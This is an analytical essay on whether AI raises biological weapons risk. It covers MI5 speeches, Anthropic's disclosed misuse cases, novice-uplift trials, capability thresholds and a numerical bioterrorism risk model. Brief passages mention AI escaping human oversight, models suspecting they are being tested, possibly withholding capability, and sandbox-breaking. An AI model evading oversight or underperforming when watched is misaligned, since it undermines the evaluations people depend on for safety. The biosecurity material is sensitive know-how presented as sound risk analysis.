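*How to solve AI biosecurity* includes the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 salmonella attack in its history of rogue actors. That September, cult members contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants, hoping to keep opponents away from a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The attack was exposed only about a year later, when the cult was falling apart and its leader accused his own deputies.

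Doctors had treated the patients and health officers had looked for the source without knowing that a crime had taken place. The cause is normally unknown at the start of an outbreak. Whether it is nature, a laboratory accident or an attack, the first tasks are to detect the disease, identify it, treat the sick and slow the spread. The British and American governments therefore each cover natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks in a single biosecurity strategy.

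AI does not obviously change this. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI models can modify existing viruses but cannot invent one unlike anything known. It calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled attacks, supplemented by a few AI-specific measures. Manheim goes further, saying that the vast majority of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Some of that work has gone backwards in the United States, where the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, according to Transformer.

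A joint plan for natural and deliberate outbreaks has limits. Attackers can start outbreaks in several cities on the same day and try again after a failure, so responding to an attack also requires detectives. But preparing for outbreaks is useful even if no terrorist ever uses AI, because natural pandemics will happen anyway. An analyst who counts only prevented attacks will undervalue that preparation. It is also a mistake to count all government biosecurity spending as spending against AI misuse.

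### Two speeches by the head of MI5

McCallum gives an annual public speech on threats to the United Kingdom. The speeches of October 2025 and October 2026 are unusual evidence of where an agency that investigates terrorists every day places AI among its concerns.

In 2025 McCallum discussed AI last, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said would-be terrorists were already trying to use it for propaganda, "weapons research" and reconnaissance of targets, but he did not mention biological weapons. He spent more time on "non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human oversight and control, and said MI5 needed to start scoping out that risk. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that AI may never "mean" harm and could still cause it. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) took its headline from this passage.

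A year later he said his teams had "caught terrorists" trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI had added "a new twist". LBC quotes him calling biological weapons "not yet realised" but "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". He also discussed the risks "posed by AI itself", which he called the alignment problem. He said humans had never experienced an actor able to out-think them, and that this was "genuinely novel". In the questions afterwards, he distinguished two dangers from biological misuse, that AI could pass dangerous knowledge to people who lack it and that it could generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

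The agency raised loss of control in both speeches and added the biological weapon in the second, which suggests that its concern about misaligned AI was not new.

The 2026 speech also does not rank the two risks against each other. McCallum put bioweapons first among the ways people might misuse AI. He said alignment lay "beyond" misuse, which may mean only that it was his next topic, and he asked for serious attention to it without saying how much. His claims also rest on different evidence. MI5 has caught people using AI for reconnaissance. It has a long record of terrorists wanting biological weapons, but McCallum reported no attempt that used AI. The usual method hardly applies to misaligned AI, because an agency cannot look up how often such an actor has tried before, and its intent is in doubt when it may not "mean" anything.

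Nobody outside government can check the assessments behind a speech like this, but McCallum offered his experience as a reason to listen. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying that in 30 years he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats", had learned to assess their credibility and urgency soberly, and was "not easy to alarm". That experience is directly relevant to judging terrorists but less useful for judging an AI system with aims of its own, as his remarks about novelty imply.

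McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, housed in MI5's headquarters. Its assessments combine secret and public information and are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Staff from the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, contribute expertise. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays reporting by Politico. McCallum wanted to stop agencies from issuing conflicting assessments. Ministers will still decide how to respond.

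Such a centre could fill a gap by combining what intelligence agencies know about the people involved with what AI companies see users ask their models to do. An assessment of intent, capability and opportunity needs both. Anthropic admitted in the documentation for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, quoted by Transformer, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict the information. It has since pointed out that AI companies will continue to see threat-relevant activity that governments cannot.

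### The five cases that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. The table is based on Singh's (2026) account in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

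| Research | Reported link to a state | Peaceful use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Military research institute | Vaccines and treatments | Anthropic's safety classifier blocked the request in May 2026 |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | None given; the researcher was outside the US | Recognising dangerous natural strains | Classifiers withheld the stronger models; weaker ones helped for several weeks |
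| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | State-associated disease laboratory | Learning to weaken viruses | Claude prepared the whole application in about an hour |
| A system for designing compounds based on venoms | State-supported research programme | Painkillers and antidepressants | Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | National public research programme | Therapies | Anthropic banned the account |

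None of the five cases in Anthropic's report resembles the usual misuse scenario of a lone attacker. The users were working scientists, most of them with ties to a state, so the cases mainly bear on state programmes. They don't rule out lone attackers, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report, and a novice who asks crudely for a weapon may be refused and never become a case study. Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, notes that Google told the BBC about a cruder attempt, in which someone tried to get complete instructions for biological weapons from its Gemini model.

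For scientists with laboratories and funding, intent is more in doubt than capability or opportunity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm", and that the cases "provide evidence of capability" without demonstrating that anyone would use it for a weapon. Anthropic's own report nevertheless introduces the cases as attempts at "malicious activity". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that users do not announce a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". He was concerned by research at a military institute to make a virus more dangerous, but he did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon.

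The experts who reacted most strongly relied on other grounds to infer the intent that the cases did not show. Weber reviewed the report before publication, and in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber believes several states already have illegal programmes, so a military laboratory's request looks to him like part of one. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance. She saw it as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances.

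Koblentz is more cautious. Wain-Hobson quotes him as saying that it is "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding, and whether there is other evidence that the country has an active programme. Anthropic had some of this information, but it withheld names, so outsiders cannot make this assessment themselves.

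Wain-Hobson objects that the scientists had tried to hide who they were, which conscientious researchers do not do. Concealment is a fair reason for suspicion, especially in the toxin case, where Anthropic thought the researcher had deliberately described the agents vaguely in progress reports. But Anthropic does not allow access from some countries, so a scientist there who wants to use Claude for ordinary work also has to hide. Secrecy alone therefore does not distinguish weapons work from vaccine work.

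Other scientists doubted that the AI had made much difference. Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, said scientists could have achieved every example he had seen without AI, though he accepted that AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, did not think current chatbots had transformed the threat, but said that models specialised in biology might. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave only limited uplift in the bird flu case. None of these views contradicts Weber's view of what the scientists were doing.

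The virologist Kristian Andersen described the chikungunya work as basic research. He also worried that companies like Anthropic can decide which science is too dangerous and shut it down. Esvelt read the same disclosures as a warning about defence. He saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but said the combination of faster biology, reliance on foreign raw materials for drugs and vaccines, and falling trust in health agencies would leave the United States exposed.

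The report's count of research efforts can be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes them as potentially concerning. Singh says that most were civilian science and some had dual-use potential, meaning the same results could serve medicine or a weapon. An analyst who counted all 35 as attempts to build a weapon might therefore be including vaccine research.

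## Testing whether AI makes small groups more capable

To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give an AI system to some would-be attackers, withhold it from others, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. The easiest is to give the model a biology exam. Exercises in which people write attack plans for experts to judge are closer to the real question, and trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work are closer still. AI companies also have records of what real users ask for. The more realistic tests take longer, so the laboratory results are for older models than the exam scores are.

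### Examinations in biology

By 2023, leading models were getting near-perfect scores on the most common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, according to Transformer. SecureBio then wrote a harder one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting that people normally learn from experience. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on it in 2025. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22.

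A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person could get that knowledge out of the model and use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested part of this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) by giving novices language models and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. These novices were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken, but they did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' knowledge didn't make it into their answers.

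Newer tests use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Leading models match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), whose tasks combine biology with software. In one demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA.

Agents do much worse at deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave five agents the evidence available at the time, and asked each to choose the next step. The best two met about 40 per cent of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they were failing to apply. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

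### Attack plans that experts judged

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the best-known planning exercise, which the research institute RAND ran with models from the summer of 2023. Researchers played the attackers in four invented scenarios, one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team of three had only the internet, and two other teams also had a language model. The twelve teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

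Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a team could not make up for unworkable biology with good operational planning. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

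Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The judges did not rate any plan satisfactory.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The other answered more freely, but checking its answers took time. A team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams had a model but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards came first, but judging from its chat logs and interviews, its success appeared to come from careful reading of published research. That team's plan also did not go through the formal judging, which had lowered the other scores by more than half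 a point on average.

Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating this RAND study, or a similar early experiment, as conclusive. The comparison group had just four teams, so RAND could have detected only a very large effect. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are three years old.

Small planning trials are still common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes one in which novices planned with either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. That comparison helps a developer decide whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection cited its small sample and one extreme result, then concluded that neither model gives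 novices material uplift. Both limitations are reasons to draw no firm conclusion in either direction.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

High examination scores did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. A researcher who worked on the largest public trial so far explains this in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer.

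In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them laboratory safety but not technique. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

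The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Almost everyone had expected more, including a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
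| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question it was designed for. Two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few completions would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

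The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. This analysis was post hoc (chosen after the trial), so 1.4 is a best guess and not an established effect. However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no uplift. The upper limit of the interval makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for people like these using the models of that time.

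The smaller results mostly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

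The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they worked four hours a day, could not study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate.

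Many readers took the result as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge was holding novices back. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, challenged this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, so the manual assembly looked like the main obstacle.

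But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 out of 29 is 41 per cent. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the handwork anyway. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If they are right, a repeat of the trial today could find more uplift even if novices were no better at the handwork.

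No such repeat appears to be public as of December 2026. Reflection describes its own laboratory trials as early-stage. Anyone estimating what a novice could do in a laboratory with a current model has to extrapolate from models more than a year old.

### What developers and official reviews conclude about newer models

Developers compare their test results with *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which a developer or government has said it will require extra safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new types of weapon, if it can replace the world-leading specialist that even a well-resourced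 team would otherwise need to recruit.

CB-1 therefore describes people fairly similar to the participants in the Hong trial. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but admits that it is hard to be fully confident of this. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. None of the tests that Anthropic lists involved novices working in a laboratory. The company also plans to drop one automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell. The CB-1 decision is a precaution and does not prove that novices can now build weapons.

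Anthropic concluded that the same model had not reached CB-2. Its reasons included the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would notice. The company had asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends a good deal on which experts a company asks.

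Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same two conclusions, as did the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the latest decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have changed it. He compares the steady small improvements to the slow heating of water with a frog in it, and doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. Decisions are also hard to compare over time because the definitions change. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

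Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest Claude models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model held back its biological knowledge during a test, the measured uplift would be too low.

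Official reviews are similarly cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026 records only that several companies could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, looked mainly at specialised biological design tools. It concluded that these tools could design simple things such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data did not exist. It also stressed that a design is harmless until someone makes it in a laboratory.

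Part of that assessment may already be out of date. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people. The designers were also specialists with a laboratory, so the work is much stronger evidence of what experts can do with AI than of what a novice can do.

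### Evidence from actual users

Records of real use have one advantage over any experiment because the people in them are not playing a part. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic restricted or banned in 2026, for example, had their own reasons for asking. An analyst can use such records to learn which kinds of people seek this help and what they ask for, which a planning exercise with hired researchers cannot reveal.

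Estimating uplift from Anthropic's cases is harder because there is no comparison group. When a scientist finishes a grant application in an hour with Claude, nobody knows what the same scientist would have written without it. Most of the people in these cases had institutions and colleagues behind them, so they might have written much the same document without Claude, a few weeks later.

The records also miss some users. A company sees only what users do on its own systems and reports only what it notices. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. A shortage of novices in the published cases could mean that few novices try, that refusals turn them away early, or that they use other models. Each explanation implies a different estimate of the threat, and public information is not enough to choose between them.

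### Why novices and experts gain different amounts

AI could help experts a great deal and novices only a little, even if both got the same advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of giving bad advice on each one. A novice who follows all of it has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of avoiding every mistake, or about 35 per cent. An expert who spots four out of five bad suggestions has only a 2 per cent chance of error at each step, and so a 0.98¹⁰ chance of avoiding every mistake, or about 82 per cent. Even with perfect advice, the novice could still fail at the hands-on work in any step.

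Anthropic saw this pattern with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who did not carried them forward. The model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem, but it readily revised its plan when someone objected. Experts also ask better questions. The hints that improved the agents' choices in the LabBench test were only a sentence long, but writing one requires some knowledge of the subject.

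Trials that compare people with and without AI offer some evidence that it makes small groups more capable. In OpenAI's early 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about biological threats. With AI, the biologists' accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher out of ten and the students' were 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic later reported a larger effect with newer models. In its 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even their best plans were not fully viable.

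The people who gain most may be experts in a neighbouring field, who can already work in a laboratory but lack one area of knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that they could use AI to bridge disciplines. Anthropic tested something similar by asking five teams of biologists and language-model specialists to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two teams included experts in plant disease. The judges could not reliably tell these two teams' plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams is a very small sample, and the exercise tested only written plans.

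The case for strong uplift among experts is thus weaker than it may seem, because it rests mostly on documents and opinions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports laboratory results, including a 79-fold gain in the efficiency of one standard procedure from changes GPT-5 devised. But OpenAI sells the model, and one procedure is a small part of a project. No published laboratory trial seems to have randomly given AI to some experts and not to others.

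If novices gain little from AI, most of the violent people whom the police encounter still cannot carry out a biological attack. That could change quickly, because there are many such people and better advice would remove some of the mistakes that stopped novices in 2025. Agents that depend less on skilful questioning could remove more. A trial of novices with current models would therefore be worth running even if it found no gain.

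Strong uplift for experts would help far fewer people, but a skilled insider might need help with only one or two steps. A small group might need to recruit one fewer person. In Anthropic's exercises, experts rated Mythos 5.1 as very strong at logistics and at reviewing research, jobs a group would otherwise have to give to another member. A smaller group is less likely to give itself away, so AI could make an attack harder to detect even if it did not make the laboratory work easier.

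## From test results to the probability of an attack

Suppose a trial found that AI enabled one novice in ten to do laboratory work they couldn't have done without it. To estimate how many people would die as a result, an analyst would also need to estimate how many people would want to use the help, how many would fail for other reasons, and what would happen if one of them succeeded. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the few public attempts to carry this calculation through to a number. Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy.

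His model covers only epidemics that a lone actor starts on purpose. A lone actor can be up to five people, provided no terrorist organisation or state directs them. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. A catastrophe means a million deaths, a hundred times that threshold, so its probability is lower than the probabilities he gives.

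Righetti's central estimate is that, without further advances in AI, such an epidemic has a 0.15 per cent chance, or about one in 670, of happening in any year. If AI systems passed two thresholds of ability and nobody added safeguards, he thinks the chance would rise to about 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 per cent ranges are wide, and the one for the higher probability runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

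### The six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. These are the central values from his results, without any effect from AI.

| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
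|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

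In his own table, Righetti mislabels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped. His detailed estimates show that the numbers are success rates.

The numbers of people are the best-supported estimates. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 year groups, a figure that allows for smaller classes and outdated skills among older people, then by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

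Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Righetti calculates from the answers that about 11 per cent of people with biology doctorates would succeed. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the figure for highly skilled people at 55 to 75 per cent. Righetti settled on an estimate of 20 per cent.

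Persistence affects this parameter too. Righetti estimates from past plots and the survey that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. He checked this against how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions. Novices rarely succeed quickly, so most of their predicted successes come from the few who would keep going for a year or more. AI would therefore make a large difference only if it helped people who now give up within a few months.

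To bound the chance of success for attackers who would not be stopped, Righetti looked at other crimes. Eighteen of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, a rate he considered too high for a lone attacker. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, which he considered too low. He also raised his estimate because somebody who has mastered difficult laboratory work is probably more competent than the average terrorist.

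He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. This gives 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20. The death toll comes from records of natural epidemics.

### Working the example

With these central values, the annual chance of an attack is:

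- biology doctorates: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 = 20,100 capable people, and 20,100 × 0.3 per million = 0.60 per cent
- science graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 = 52,000 capable people, and 52,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.16 per cent
- other people: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.26 = 52,000 capable people, and 52,000 × 0.01 per million = 0.05 per cent

The total chance of an attack is 0.81 per cent a year. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent a year, close to Righetti's 0.15. But at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that means about 4,000 expected deaths a year, twice his headline figure.

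The gap arises because Righetti ran a simulation instead of multiplying central values. He gave each parameter a range, had a computer draw a value from every range and multiply them, and repeated this 100,000 times. His headline figure is the median, or middle, result. The 2.5 million deaths, however, is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. He models the death toll with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If 90 per cent of such a distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million deaths, as he assumes, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Righetti does not give this explanation explicitly, but his headline results fit it, since they imply about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic both with and without better AI.

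This affects any comparison with another risk, because expected deaths are a mean and his 2,000 is a median. A lognormal curve with his median and his range (146 to 35,000 deaths a year) has a mean of about 8,000. The same rough calculation raises the AI scenario's 14,000 deaths to nearly 60,000. Under this curve, about half of his epidemics would kill more than a million people, so the annual probability of a catastrophe from this source would be a little under 0.1 per cent, rising to about 0.5 per cent with the more capable AI.

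### What moves the answer

Righetti defines the AI scenario by the results of two trials that someone could run. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, from 1 to 11 per cent. In the other, AI lets graduates write an attack plan that national security judges score at 7 out of 9, about twice the average score of the teams in RAND's planning exercise. The trial of 153 novices found no gain close to ten points.

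Passing these thresholds is not all that changes in the scenario. Righetti also doubles laboratory success among biologists, raises it tenfold among other people, and doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, on the grounds that more people attempt something when they expect it to work. Adding the changes one after another to the central values shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
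|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success rises to 40% and other people's to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

Less than a third of the increase comes from the effect the laboratory trial would measure. Almost half comes from the assumption about willingness, which no laboratory trial could test. The planning threshold adds nothing, because Righetti assumes that better plans roughly cancel out the lower ability of the people AI has newly made capable.

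Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk at the start but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60 per cent.

The next table covers uncertainty, which is separate from the effect of AI. It starts from the original values and moves one parameter at a time from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90 per cent range.

| Parameter | Range | Annual chance of an epidemic |
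|---|---|---|
| Biologists' willingness to try | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% |
| Number of biologists | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% |
| Biologists' laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Graduates' willingness to try | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.44% |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% |

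Biologists' willingness changes the probability most, by a factor of more than twenty. The number of deaths per epidemic does not affect the probability, but it changes expected deaths by a factor of one hundred. Righetti also says these two parameters are the main sources of uncertainty in his starting estimate.

The parameters also amplify each other's effects. In Righetti's simulations, raising only graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. Righetti also models a scenario in which AI helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability is only slightly higher, at 1.3 per cent, but he estimates 52,000 deaths a year because each epidemic is worse.

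### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025 and entered their own values. They included Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats, and Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who led a large study of the risks of virus research. Each reviewer also gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's output.

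| Source | Epidemic, no further AI help | Epidemic, AI scenario | Deaths a year, no further AI help | Deaths a year, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4) | 1.0% (0.15–13) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

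The medians are close to Righetti's estimates, although his are somewhat higher in the AI scenario. Individual answers differed far more, and for some parameters one reviewer's whole 90 per cent range lay outside another's. Medians can also mislead. In the experts' row, the probability triples but deaths rise by only two-fifths, which can happen because the reviewer who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the next.

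The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The people Williams and colleagues surveyed had not seen his numbers. On the most comparable question, they put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3 per cent, rising to about 2 per cent with more capable AI. Righetti suspects that their figures are higher partly because they include laboratory accidents. The survey is a better check, but it is not fully independent, since he used other answers from it to set his parameters.

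### How far to trust the guess about intent

Righetti counts people as trying if they spend at least a month of serious effort on a virus meant to start an epidemic. Hardly anyone is known to have done this. He reviewed past cases of terrorists who sought unconventional weapons and judged that about two science graduates in thirty years might have pursued an epidemic if they could. His central rate of 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year implies many more, since twenty million graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years.

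He has reason to estimate a higher number than the public record shows, because police do not publicise every plot and people who give up early leave no trace. Some experts told him the true number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin is more than thirty times the public count.

But part of the gap appears to come from an arithmetic error. In his appendix, Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with the 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War. Among about 175 million adults, that is one plot per 400 million adults per year. In the main text he gives this rate as 32 plots per 400 million, which is 32 times too high, and takes it as plausible for epidemic terrorism. He ends the appendix with a best guess that one person in a billion would attempt such an attack in a given year, while the model uses about one graduate in 33 million.

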